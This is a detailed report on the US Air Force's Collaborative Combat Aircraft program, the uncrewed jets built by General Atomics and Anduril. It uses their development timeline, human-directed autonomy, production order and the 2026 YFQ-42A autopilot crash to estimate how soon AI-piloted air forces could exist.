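# Collaborative Combat Aircraft as a benchmark for how soon AI-piloted forces could exist

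## What Collaborative Combat Aircraft are and what would count as an AI-piloted force

A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies and fights alongside crewed fighters under human direction. The US Air Force program that buys these jets has the same name. The first two types flew in 2025, and the Air Force ordered both into production in June 2026. The program is therefore useful evidence of how soon a country could have an AI-piloted force, meaning enough combat aircraft to matter in a war, flown by software that also makes the tactical decisions.

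The Air Force buys CCAs in generations called increments, each with its own competition and requirements. Increment 1 has two aircraft. General Atomics, an established drone maker, builds the FQ-42, and Anduril, a younger defense company, builds the FQ-44. The prototypes have a Y prefix, as in YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. General Atomics started from an experimental drone designed more for endurance than for speed and maneuverability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), a briefing paper for members of Congress. Anduril got its design by buying the company that had developed it. For Increment 2, the Air Force planned, as of late 2025, to work with more than 20 companies, including some that lost the first round.

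A CCA is smaller than the fighters it accompanies but far bigger than the quadcopters that the word "drone" now brings to mind. The Jerusalem Post described the YFQ-44A as looking like "a miniature fighter jet without windows". CCAs are big enough to carry the AIM-120, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile. The YFQ-44A carries its missiles under the wings, while the YFQ-42A has an internal bay. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reports a test launch from that bay.

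D'Urso (2026) writes in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that the Air Force will initially pair CCAs only with the crewed F-22, its current air-superiority fighter, while it considers the F-35A, the F-16 and two versions of the F-15. The Congressional Research Service describes the F-47, a fighter in development that is meant to replace the F-22, as part of the same [family of systems as CCA](#).

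The first fleet will mainly conduct air-to-air combat and will also extend the sensor range of crewed fighters, according to Trevithick (2026) in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. Later missions could include ground attack, reconnaissance and jamming.

The main argument for CCAs is that they cost less than crewed fighters. In May 2026 the Air Force secretary told Congress that the service had 1,098 fighters, fewer than the 1,145 the law requires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure*. Crewed fighters cost too much to close such gaps quickly, let alone to build the larger force the Air Force wants against China's long-range missiles and air defenses. A CCA is meant to cost a third as much as an F-35, or less than about $30 million. The Air Force classifies the actual price, but Colonel Timothy Helfrich,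 who oversees its purchases of fighters and advanced aircraft, says the program is meeting or beating the target, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

At that price, three CCAs cost as much as one F-35. Officials also expect to save on upkeep, because operators can train in simulation while the airframes stay on the ground. Large numbers of cheap aircraft also give an enemy more targets. In 2023, General Kenneth Wilsbach, now the Air Force's chief of staff, said the enemy would have to decide "is that something that I have to use some munitions on", according to the January 2025 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)*.

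### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

Two kinds of software replace the pilot. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft stable and flies a commanded path, including takeoff and landing. Mission autonomy decides how to carry out a task such as patrolling, flying in formation or intercepting another aircraft. Suppose a pilot assigns a CCA to patrol a block of sky. The mission autonomy works out where to fly and when to turn, and the flight autonomy moves the throttle and control surfaces to make each turn.

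Helfrich drew this distinction between flight and mission autonomy at a conference in early 2026. Cantwell (2026), a retired Air Force general, explains in *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* that flight autonomy is safety-critical and closely tied to one airframe, so engineers change it with care. Keeping mission autonomy separate lets them update it often, or replace it with another company's product, without changing the flight software. A government-owned interface standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), makes such replacements possible.

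The distinction also matters for forecasting. Drones have taken off and landed by themselves for years, so a successful first flight is little evidence that software can fight. Mission autonomy is newer and harder. According to Cantwell, the unit working out how to use CCAs trains mission autonomy much as an instructor trains a student pilot, starting with holding position and avoiding traffic and moving to complex tactics later.

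The Air Force calls these aircraft "semi-autonomous", meaning that they fly themselves while people assign tasks and authorize the use of weapons. Anduril defines the term as having "no operator with a stick and throttle", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*.

### One mission, step by step

A short mission shows who does what. No single test supplies all of it, so the steps below come from several.

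Before takeoff, people on the ground do most of the work. They load the weapons, run the checks, upload a mission plan and start the autonomous taxi and takeoff. Airmen of the Experimental Operations Unit (EOU), which develops the first tactics for CCAs, did all of this with a YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to McDonald in *USAF EOU conducts experimental testing of Anduril Industries' YFQ-44A*. Once an operator presses the button to start taxi and takeoff, the flight autonomy takes over. The fighter pilot has no part in this step and may be taking off from a different base.

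On patrol, a fighter pilot gives the CCA its orders. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes a test in early 2026 in which an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20, an older General Atomics jet drone standing in for a CCA, to change waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and carry out a simulated engagement. In October an F-22 pilot did something similar with a real CCA, the YFQ-44A. D'Urso reports that the Air Force called the pilot a "quarterback" because he gave high-level directives, which the aircraft's software turned into maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. He directed one CCA, while the Air Force's planning has assumed two per advanced fighter.

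The best public example of an intercept is the YFQ-44A's first live missile shot, in July 2026. The aircraft took off and its software received a target track, a running record of another aircraft's position and heading. An operator then told the YFQ-44A to engage, and it fired. That operator was evidently not in a fighter cockpit, since an F-22 pilot first directed a YFQ-44A in flight three months later. In normal use, the order could come from the fighter pilot. Either way, a person decides whether to release a weapon, a rule set out in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The software carries out the steps after the order by itself, within limits the pilot has set.

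The YFQ-44A returns at the push of a button and lands itself while an operator monitors it. An Anduril executive told Janes that the operator is "on the loop" but not in it. The ground crew then downloads the flight data, checks the aircraft and unloads any remaining weapons. Pilots will also want to know why the aircraft acted as it did. The EOU's commander wants the software's explanations to be in "pilot language", and outside partners are still building the tools for that.

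### From prototype contract to first unit

The Air Force buys a new aircraft in stages, and each stage is evidence of something different.

A prototype contract pays a company to design and build test aircraft. General Atomics and Anduril won theirs in April 2024, which at that point showed only that there was a budget and an intention to build the aircraft. A first flight shows that the airframe works, but it may show very little about autonomy. The YFQ-42A made its first flight under the control of a ground station, whereas the YFQ-44A flew semi-autonomously from the start. A forecaster who recorded both only as "first flight" would miss this difference.

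Weapons tests progress from safer steps to more dangerous ones. The YFQ-44A first carried inert missiles so that engineers could see how it handled. The team then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon before firing a live missile. That shot, in July, was at a digital target, so it tested the launch sequence and the links supporting it, but not whether a CCA can shoot down an aircraft that is trying to get away.

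The production order is the contract to build aircraft for use. The Air Force awarded it for Increment 1 on June 17, 2026, about a month before that first live shot, so an order does not mean that testing is over. It shows that the Air Force was willing to commit money to both designs. The aircraft then arrive in batches called production lots. The June contracts cover the first three lots, and the Air Force has not said how it will divide them between the two companies.

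The last stage is initial operational capability (IOC), the point at which a first unit can use the system for real missions. IOC is hard to forecast because the service sets its own criteria. It could wait for software that handles complex air combat, or it could accept much less to field the aircraft sooner. The Air Force appears to be in a hurry. In its *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, Helfrich is quoted as saying that an "85% solution" in a warfighter's hands today beats a perfect one that never arrives. He also describes the first mission autonomy as a minimum viable product that the Air Force will keep improving. An early IOC would therefore be stronger evidence about the schedule than about what the software can do.

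### Four milestones

People who ask when AI-piloted forces will exist may have any of four things in mind, and the answers could lie many years apart.

Milestone 1, which has already been reached, is a demonstration in which software flies a combat jet through tactical tasks in a test. Besides the missile shots, CCAs running Shield AI's Hivemind software have flown in a multi-ship formation and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). Turkish and Australian programs both fired missiles from similar drones at physical targets in December 2025, before the United States did. Testers choose the conditions of a test, though, so milestone 1 is the weakest of the four as evidence about war.

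Milestone 2 is a first operational unit, with its own aircraft, crews and maintainers, that a commander could send to fight. IOC is the nearest official marker. Some parts of such a unit already exist. EOU members, rather than engineers or test pilots, ran every sortie in their exercise with the YFQ-44A. *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Air Force has taken delivery of an FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. But the EOU exists to experiment, and although its sorties show that ordinary operators can handle the aircraft, they don't establish that a squadron could take them to war.

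Milestone 3 is a fleet large enough to affect a major war. There is no agreed threshold, but one reasonable test is whether an opponent would have to change its plans, and whether the fleet would still matter after a few weeks of losses. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives official targets of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, reports plans for at least 500 by 2032. Compared with today's 1,098 fighters, 150 CCAs would be about one for every seven, and 500 would be nearly one for every two. A fleet of 150 looks like a useful supplement, while 500 would be hard for an enemy to ignore, provided the aircraft had enough missiles, bases and working software.

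Milestone 4 is a force that can fight without crewed aircraft or continuous human direction. It would have to keep fighting when no fighter pilot was nearby and when jamming had cut the link to operators on the ground. Fighting without a pilot nearby is closer, because operators on the ground can already task a CCA, and the Air Force has described the aircraft as potentially able to fly alone or in small groups. Fighting without the link is further off, because the Air Force has ruled out letting CCAs use weapons without human authorization.

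The CCA program bears directly on the first three milestones. It has produced demonstrations, it is supposed to produce a first unit, and its production lots will show how fast a fleet can grow. It offers only indirect evidence on milestone 4, because the Air Force is not trying to build such a force. In a 2025 report to Congress, the service called CCAs an enhancement to crewed aircraft, not a replacement. Forecasters can still learn from how quickly the mission autonomy improves and how much pilots come to leave to it. In *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* (Seck, 2026), Helfrich says that pilots new to the aircraft wanted to control every detail, but with experience they began to say "Nah, I don't need to see that." Their growing comfort makes it easier for one pilot to direct several CCAs. Whether a government would let the aircraft fight with nobody directing them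 is a political decision, and the program's schedule can't be used to predict when that might happen.

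## Choosing a start date: research and concepts before April 2024

How fast the CCA program has moved depends on the start date. The YFQ-42A first flew on August 27, 2025, which the U.S. Air Force described as "less than two years from program launch". But the aircraft also builds on laboratory work that began in late 2014, almost eleven years before the flight. Both figures are correct, but only the longer one includes that earlier work, and a forecaster who uses the wrong one could be off by most of a decade.

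There are about ten plausible start dates, but the end points are easier to identify. The YFQ-42A was the first CCA to fly, the YFQ-44A followed in October 2025, and the production order came on June 17, 2026.

### Cheap jets from the laboratory

The earliest of these dates comes from the Air Force Research Laboratory's work on what the Air Force calls "attritable" combat drones, which are cheap enough that a commander could afford to lose some of them. *AFRL's XQ-67A makes 1st successful flight* (Castrejon, 2024) traces the effort to late 2014 and early 2015, when the laboratory's engineers sketched their own designs to work out what such an aircraft would have to do.

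Those studies led to the XQ-58A Valkyrie. Kratos, a company best known for target drones, won the contract to develop it in July 2016, according to AIN's *First Flight Low Cost Loyal Wingman* (2019). The aircraft first flew on March 5, 2019, for 76 minutes, two years and eight months after the contract. The U.S. Air Force's *XQ-58A Valkyrie demonstrator completes inaugural flight* similarly gives the development time as a "little over 2.5 years".

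The XQ-58A was a demonstrator, and its five planned flights were to test its basic systems, its aerodynamics, and how it launched and landed without a runway. The laboratory meant to add sensors, autonomy and weapons once the airframe was shown to work. So the 2019 flight is good evidence only of how quickly a company can build a cheap jet. Neither CCA is a version of the XQ-58A, although the Air Force still uses the XQ-58A to practice teaming. In a test that the laboratory announced in July 2025, F-16 and F-15E pilots each controlled two of them, according to Gordon's *In ‘Crucial’ Test, F-16 and F-15 Pilots Control Drone Wingmen* (2025).

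### Skyborg and the first portable autonomy

The laboratory gave the software its own program, Skyborg, in October 2018. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Skyborg program seeks industry input for artificial intelligence initiative*, the team hoped to have a prototype autonomous combat aircraft in early operational use as soon as 2023. In July 2020 the U.S. Air Force created a pool of companies to compete for up to $400 million in Skyborg orders.

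Skyborg's software first flew on April 29, 2021, in a small Kratos jet called the UTAP-22 Mako. It flew basic maneuvers for a little over two hours to show that it was safe, according to C4ISRNET's *The Air Force's first Skyborg autonomous drone prototype made its first flight* (2021). On June 24, the team flew it in General Atomics' MQ-20, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Skyborg Successfully Integrates into Orange Flag Large Force Test Event*. The MQ-20 is a jet drone that later stood in for a CCA in tests with the F-22. On October 26, the software flew two MQ-20s at once, which communicated with each other to coordinate their flight, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

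One government-owned package had flown aircraft from two manufacturers, and A-GRA is based on the same idea of portability. The tasks were simple, though. The software could fly, navigate, communicate and stay coordinated with a second aircraft, most of which is closer to flight autonomy than to mission autonomy. A forecaster can reasonably date portable autonomy for combat drones to 2021, but the software could not yet fight.

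Skyborg also missed its date. Trimble's *U.S. Air Force Looks Beyond 2023 For Skyborg Fielding* reports that Brigadier General Dale White, then in charge of buying fighters and advanced aircraft, said the Air Force was no longer committed to fielding an early capability by the end of fiscal 2023. The technology moved instead into a development program that feeds CCA, for which the Air Force wanted more than $100 million over two years. White called the move "a graduation exercise" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Wildly Successful’ Skyborg Will Become Program of Record*. That fairly describes what happened to the research, but a forecaster who had relied on the 2019 goal would have been wrong by years.

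### What the two companies had already built

General Atomics had flown an aircraft related to its CCA, the XQ-67A, before it won the contract to build a CCA. In 2018 the Air Force Research Laboratory began discussing a method borrowed from carmakers, who build several models on one chassis. Its engineers called the shared chassis a "genus" and the aircraft built on it "species". They envisioned two species, a slower aircraft that would carry sensors for a long time and a faster, more maneuverable one that would carry weapons. Five companies worked on the idea at first, and General Atomics went on to build the XQ-67A as the sensor aircraft.

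Sources disagree about when the laboratory chose the General Atomics design. Castrejon, writing for the laboratory, says that it decided to build the design at the end of 2021, and that the XQ-67A was "just over two years in the making" when it flew on February 28, 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Logs First Flight of General Atomics’ Autonomous XQ-67 Drone* reports that the laboratory awarded contracts to General Atomics and Kratos in 2021 and chose between them only in February 2023, one year before the flight. The laboratory is probably the better authority on its own decision, but the disagreement shows that the choice of start date can halve a development time.

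General Atomics based its CCA design, the YFQ-42A, on the XQ-67A, according to its *GA-ASI Selected to Build CCA for AFLCMC* (2024). The YFQ-42A flew 18 months after the XQ-67A. General Atomics has claimed that the common core of its Gambit family of drones makes up about 70 percent of each aircraft's price. That share doesn't measure design work, but the claim suggests that much of the YFQ-42A was not new. The company could also test autonomy software on the MQ-20 and the XQ-67A before the YFQ-42A existed.

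Anduril's aircraft began as a drone designed to play the enemy in fighter pilots' training. Blue Force Technologies, a small company in North Carolina, started work on it in 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid for the work from a fund for small businesses, according to its *AFRL program advances unmanned air system used for training U.S. fighter pilots*. The first money covered requirements, design and a structural test article. A second contract, initially worth $9 million, covered 12 months of more detailed design and ground tests of the engine, with options to build up to four aircraft.

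In 2023 the Air Force canceled its requirement for a training drone and abandoned the design, by then called Fury. Aviation Week's *Anduril Buys Advanced UAV Jet Designer Blue Force Technologies* reports that Fury had already passed its critical design review, which checks that a design is detailed enough to build. Anduril announced its purchase of Blue Force, Fury's designer, on September 7 of that year. Anduril (2023) said that Blue Force had tested the flight software aboard VISTA, a modified F-16 also used in AI dogfighting research, and the engine's air path on the ground.

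When the Air Force picked the two companies in April 2024, General Atomics had flown an aircraft closely related to its CCA, while Anduril had a reviewed design but no aircraft. Yet Anduril's CCA flew only about two months after General Atomics' did, and without a ground pilot steering it. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a finished design may give nearly as much of a head start as a flying demonstrator. Government contracts understate what that head start cost, because Anduril bought Blue Force for an undisclosed sum and then spent its own money on Fury.

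### Kendall's decision and the figure of 1,000

Frank Kendall, who became Air Force secretary in 2021, decided in stages to buy combat drones, a purchase that none of this research had required. In December 2021 he told Politico that he would seek money for two drones to accompany fighters and bombers. The War Zone's *Two New Secret Drone Programs Could Emerge* quotes him: "I am going to try to get them started in ‘23". On March 3, 2022, he made the idea part of his official priorities. According to Pope's *Kendall details ‘Seven Operational Imperatives’ & how they forge the Future Force*, he said the next air-superiority program would team a crewed fighter with much cheaper uncrewed combat aircraft.

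Kendall himself used roughly this date in April 2024, when he said in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards* that the service had announced its intent "just over two years ago".

The speech stated an intent but did not start a program. The next day, Darlene Costello, a senior acquisition official, told reporters that the Air Force was studying whether such aircraft would help in combat and be worth their cost. They would not become a program of record, meaning an approved program with its own funding, that year, according to Military Times' *Air Force aims to sharpen vision for teaming pilots with drones* (2022). The Air Force made its large funding request a year later, in the March 2023 budget. Kendall called CCA a "major new start", and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the $522 million for research and development was ten times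 the previous amount.

Congress then passed the budget late. Until it did, stopgap funding let the Air Force spend some money from the previous year, but most of the new program had to wait. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The 5 Firms Selected to Build the Air Force’s Fleet* describes much of CCA as on hold in January 2024. The Air Force chose its two builders only after the budget became law. That was nearly 26 months after Kendall's speech, and at least some of that time went to waiting for money rather than to engineering.

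The figure of 1,000 aircraft also comes from this period. Kendall gave it in a speech on March 7, 2023, and based it on two CCAs for each of 200 new crewed fighters and each of 300 F-35s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He called the 1,000 figure "a planning assumption" for working out things such as training and maintenance, not an inventory objective. When a reporter asked why he had counted 300 F-35s when the Air Force planned to own 1,763, he called the number "somewhat arbitrary". Two CCAs for every planned F-35 would have come to more than 3,500.

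The ratio was no firmer, since Kendall had earlier spoken of up to five CCAs per fighter. He settled on two because he feared that a more ambitious program would run late and over budget. He also expected a large round number to encourage companies to invest their own money. Thirteen months later the U.S. Air Force said it aimed for "at least 1,000", but in January 2025 the Congressional Research Service still traced the number to the same calculation. The number is better evidence of how big a market Kendall wanted companies to see than of how many aircraft the Air Force will buy.

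### The first contracts

Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman won the first CCA contracts. The Congressional Research Service dates the awards to January 2024, but that is when an Air Force official disclosed them. General Atomics' contract must have begun by October 2023, because the company had already finished a six-month first phase, which ended in a preliminary design review, when it won the next stage on April 24, 2024. The Air Force says it took "less than two years" to reach the flight on August 27, 2025. If it counted from these contracts, they began between late August and late October 2023.

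In April 2024 the Air Force continued with only Anduril and General Atomics, and asked them for "production representative" prototypes, close to what a factory would make. The General Atomics award was an option on its existing contract, so counting from April 2024 leaves out half a year of paid design work and everything before it.

### The start dates compared

The table gives the number of years from each date to the first CCA flight, on August 27, 2025, and to the production order. The Fury row uses the YFQ-44A's own first flight, in October 2025.

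| Start date | What happened | Years to first flight | Years to production order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Laboratory begins work on low-cost combat drones | almost 11 | about 11.5 |
| July 2016 | Kratos wins the XQ-58A contract | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| October 2018 | Skyborg begins | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| March 5, 2019 | XQ-58A first flies | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| 2019 | Blue Force begins the design that becomes Fury | 6 to 7 | 6.5 to 7.5 |
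| April 29, 2021 | Skyborg software first flies | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| End of 2021 | Laboratory chooses the XQ-67A design | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| March 3, 2022 | Kendall makes uncrewed wingmen a priority | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| March 13, 2023 | Budget request for CCA as a major new start | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| About September 2023 | Five companies start work under contract | about 1.9 | about 2.7 |
| April 24, 2024 | Air Force chooses two companies to build prototypes | 1.3 | 2.1 |

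For a country or company starting with nothing, the relevant rows are those for new designs. Blue Force and then Anduril took six to seven years to get from first studies to a flying aircraft. The laboratory and Kratos took a little over four to fly the simpler XQ-58A. Four to seven years is therefore a reasonable range for getting a new design to first flight. A determined government might be faster, since Fury had little public money and lost its customer halfway through. A country without experienced drone makers, or without a suitable jet engine to buy, might take longer.

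For a builder that already has a reviewed design or a related aircraft flying, as the two winners did, the right start date is about September 2023. That gives just under two years to first flight and a little under three to a production order. April 2024 is suitable only for the narrower question of how long the work takes once a customer has ordered prototypes.

The third case is a government that has decided it wants such aircraft but has not yet ordered them. March 2022 is the best start date for this case and gives 4.3 years. Starting from the 2023 budget request would shorten that by a year, but it would leave out time that other governments will also need to study the idea and find the money. By the time Kendall gave his speech, though, the XQ-58A had flown, Skyborg had coordinated two MQ-20s, and the laboratory had, by its own account, picked the XQ-67A. A government without that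 earlier work would need longer than 4.3 years, but it wouldn't have to add the full four to seven years, because it could start on a design while its officials argued over the budget.

All of these intervals end with an aircraft or an order for one, but the software is due later. The companies competing to supply the first mission autonomy have until summer 2027 to reach the standard for IOC, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That deadline is almost nine years after Skyborg began in October 2018.

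## Measuring the schedule from prototype contract to production order

The first CCA flew 490 days after the Air Force chose its two prototype builders on April 24, 2024. The production order came on day 784, just under 26 months after the choice. The table lists the main dates, counted from the same day, beside what officials or the companies had said in advance.

| Date | Event | Time since the contracts | What officials or companies had said |
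|---|---|---|---|
| April 24, 2024 | General Atomics and Anduril win prototype contracts | 0 | |
| May 1, 2025 | Air Force announces ground testing of both aircraft | 372 days | |
| August 27, 2025 | YFQ-42A first flies | 490 days | Summer 2025 |
| October 31, 2025 | YFQ-44A first flies | 555 days | Summer 2025, later mid-October |
| February 23, 2026 | Air Force announces weapons testing, starting with inert missiles | 670 days | Inert and possibly live releases before the competition ended |
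| April 6, 2026 | A YFQ-42A crashes | 712 days | |
| May 21, 2026 | YFQ-42A returns to flight | 757 days | |
| June 17, 2026 | Production order for both aircraft | 784 days | Fiscal 2026, which ended September 30 |
| July 2026 | YFQ-44A fires a live missile | about 27 months | Possibly before the competition ended |
| November 2026 | YFQ-42A fires a live missile | about 31 months | Possibly before the competition ended |

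Anduril gives 556 days for its own first flight, which puts the start of its count on April 23, 2024, within a day of the contract date. Jason Levin, a senior engineering executive at Anduril, described that period as running from "clean-sheet design to wheels-up", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, but the design was about five years older than the contract. A later company release, republished in ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI*, more accurately starts the count at Anduril's selection in April 2024.

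Everything on the schedule after November 2026 is still a plan, but Emerald Flag, the aircraft's first large exercise with crewed fighters, is close. By December 3, two aircraft of each type had flown from Nevada to Florida on their way to it, according to Trevithick and Altman (2026) in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*. The closest thing to a public date for IOC is the summer 2027 deadline for the mission autonomy, when the Air Force also plans to choose the main supplier for it. The Air Force wants "substantial operational capability" from Increment 1 before the end of the decade.

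### Promises kept and missed

Officials kept most of their dates. When ground testing began in May 2025, both aircraft were due to fly that summer, according to Rosenberg (2025) in *YFQ-42 and YFQ-44 Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototypes enter ground testing*. The YFQ-42A flew almost four weeks before the summer ended, but the YFQ-44A missed the deadline. On September 22, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink gave mid-October as the new date (FlightGlobal, 2025), and the aircraft missed that by about two weeks.

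Anduril blamed the delay to its first flight on the software. General Atomics could fly its prototype from a ground station at first and hand control to the software later, but Anduril had no ground station. Levin said that building one would have been "a step backwards", according to Defense One's *Anduril blames CCA delay on push for ‘semi-autonomous’ first flight* (2025). The company therefore waited until the aircraft could take off and land at the push of a button. A General Atomics spokesman criticized this approach, comparing it to expecting a baby to "go straight from the crib to the Air Force marathon".

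The 65 days between the two first flights are a rough measure of how much solving flight autonomy first delayed Anduril, although the companies had different starting points.

The delay could have been longer, because much of the federal government shut down in October 2025 after Congress failed to pass a budget. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, feared that the shutdown would hold up the flight, but the Air Force said it was shielding CCA to avoid any delay, according to Breaking Defense (2025). A late budget had put much of the program on hold two years earlier. The shutdown might have delayed a lower-priority program.

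The production order came early, but it is unclear by how much. In August 2025 the Air Force said it expected to decide on production in fiscal 2026 (*Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing*). The order came on June 17, 105 days, or about three and a half months, before that fiscal year ended. The Air Force called this four months ahead of schedule, but four months after June 17 is mid-October, which falls in fiscal 2027. The announcement doesn't include the baseline. Either the Air Force rounded up, or it measured against an internal schedule that ran past its public deadline.

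Weapons testing went more slowly than optimistic plans had suggested. In October 2025, Air & Space Forces Magazine expected both aircraft to move quickly to releasing inert weapons, and possibly live ones, before the Increment 1 competition ended. The Air Force began weapons testing in February 2026 with inert missiles that stayed attached to the aircraft, according to its *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* (2026). The dates in DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) confirm that neither type fired a live missile until after the production order.

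Ordering before any live shots didn't break a commitment, since nobody had firmly promised them by then, but it does complicate the claim that the order came early. A buyer can order ahead of schedule because the work went well or because it decided to ask for less proof, and both probably played a part here.

### Why it went quickly

Both companies had a head start because each already had a related aircraft flying or a design ready to build. The rest of the explanation is what the Air Force asked for and how it bought the aircraft.

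The Air Force asked for a fairly ordinary small jet. In September 2023 it sought information on CCA engines with 3,000 to 8,000 pounds of thrust, according to *Ready Player None* (Sharp, 2025), an assessment of the program for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. Light military jets and business jets typically use engines of that size, so a company can design around one already in production. That avoids developing a new engine, which is one of the slowest and riskiest jobs in aviation. Sharp also reports that the first CCAs were to have roughly the range of existing fighters and that the Air Force apparently wanted them to use runways. Neither requirement called for new technology. Kendall said he worried that the aircraft would become "gold plated".

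Anduril credits its speed partly to a simple vehicle, an intense focus on schedule, and its decision to give the Air Force access to its computer design files, according to Cushman (2025) in *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight*. The aircraft carries its missiles under the wings, so the company didn't have to design a weapons bay. But simplicity can't fully explain how quickly a company reaches first flight, because General Atomics flew first with an aircraft that has an internal bay. General Atomics' earlier work on the XQ-67A probably mattered more.

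The most important simplification may have been to buy the mission autonomy separately. This let the Air Force order airframes in June 2026 while three companies were still competing to supply the software that will direct them. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered the Pentagon's fast-track process between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. It recommended that such programs start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The CCA approach resembles the second option. It protects the aircraft's schedule, but the aircraft won't be ready to fight until the software is.

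The companies also spent money before they had to. Anduril says it funded mission autonomy itself for about a year before that software first flew on the YFQ-44A in early 2026. General Atomics said on the day of the order that manufacturing was "already well underway". This early work shortens the time between order and delivery, but a count that starts with a government contract leaves it out. Another country could match the official timeline only if its companies were willing and able to take the same financial risks.

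Anduril prepared the factory at the same time as the aircraft. Companies often build prototypes largely by hand and work out later how to make them in quantity, when they may discover that some parts are slow or expensive to produce. Mark Shushnar, who runs the company's autonomous airpower business, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Anduril had already used its full-rate production processes and tooling on the prototypes. If so, it found some of those problems before the order, though how many won't be clear until it delivers aircraft.

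Competition pushed in the same direction. For the June 2026 contracts, the Air Force asked all five original bidders for new offers instead of extending the 2024 contracts, so neither General Atomics nor Anduril could assume it would win. Having two designs also meant that trouble with one did not have to stop the program, which mattered in April.

Two aircraft are too few to show how many months each of these factors saved, but some of the factors would be easier for others to copy. A government could decide this year to ask for a simple jet with an existing engine, pay two companies to compete and buy the software separately, but it could not simply choose to have companies with reviewed designs and spare cash.

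### The crash of April 6, 2026

On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff near an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The Air Force and the company stopped flying the type while they investigated. They traced the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). General Atomics changed the software, technical authorities endorsed the changes, and the YFQ-42A flew again on May 21, 45 days after the crash.

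The center of gravity is the point at which an aircraft balances. It shifts as the engine burns fuel and crews load weapons. If lift L acts at a distance d from that point, it turns the nose up or down with a moment of L × d, and the autopilot has to move the control surfaces to balance it. If the autopilot's estimate of the center of gravity is off by a distance e, it leaves a moment of L × e unaccounted for. If its weight estimate is wrong, it miscalculates how much lift the aircraft needs.

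The YFQ-42A's type of autopilot depends heavily on such figures. Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, calls it a "non-linear inversion autopilot". It starts with the desired motion and uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements that should produce it. If the model is wrong, the movements will be too large or too small. Just after takeoff, an aircraft is slow and close to the ground, with little room to recover. General Atomics' statement doesn't give the size of the error or explain why earlier checks missed it.

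The fault was in the flight autonomy, so the crash is evidence that even this more established kind of software can fail when engineers rebuild it for a new type of aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* points out that the mission autonomy Shield AI and Collins Aerospace were developing was separate, so the crash should not count as a failure of software that makes tactical decisions.

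General Atomics built a new autopilot for the YFQ-42A. The company's president, David Alexander, told Trimble that its standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties, but on long-endurance drones that don't maneuver hard. The YFQ-42A needed what he called "a fighter autopilot", which has to allow snap turns without overstressing the airframe. He said the customer wanted the company to move quickly, and that it was doing so. By June 2026, the new autopilot had made about 43 flights.

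Forty-three flights are too few to show that an autopilot is safe, though they can reveal a fault. If the chance of losing the aircraft on any one flight is p, the chance of N flights without a loss is (1 − p) to the power N. Even a perfect record over 43 flights would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a loss rate of almost 7 percent. Ruling out a loss rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 flights without a loss. Engineers also have evidence beyond the flight count, including simulations, ground tests and a known cause.

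Helfrich said the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". He argues, most fully in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, that the program should push its prototypes and find the faults now, so that units do not find them in a war. He also said that progress "never missed a beat". EOU airmen continued their exercise at Edwards with the YFQ-44A in the week of the crash, and General Atomics continued its ground tests throughout the pause.

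Much of this is persuasive. When an aircraft with no pilot aboard crashes, the program loses money and time, but no pilot dies, and General Atomics had already built several YFQ-42As. A more cautious program might have spent longer than six weeks on extra analysis and still missed the error. The crash also had no visible effect on the schedule, since the production order came 72 days later, ahead of the public deadline. A country developing a single design would have had nothing to fly for those six weeks.

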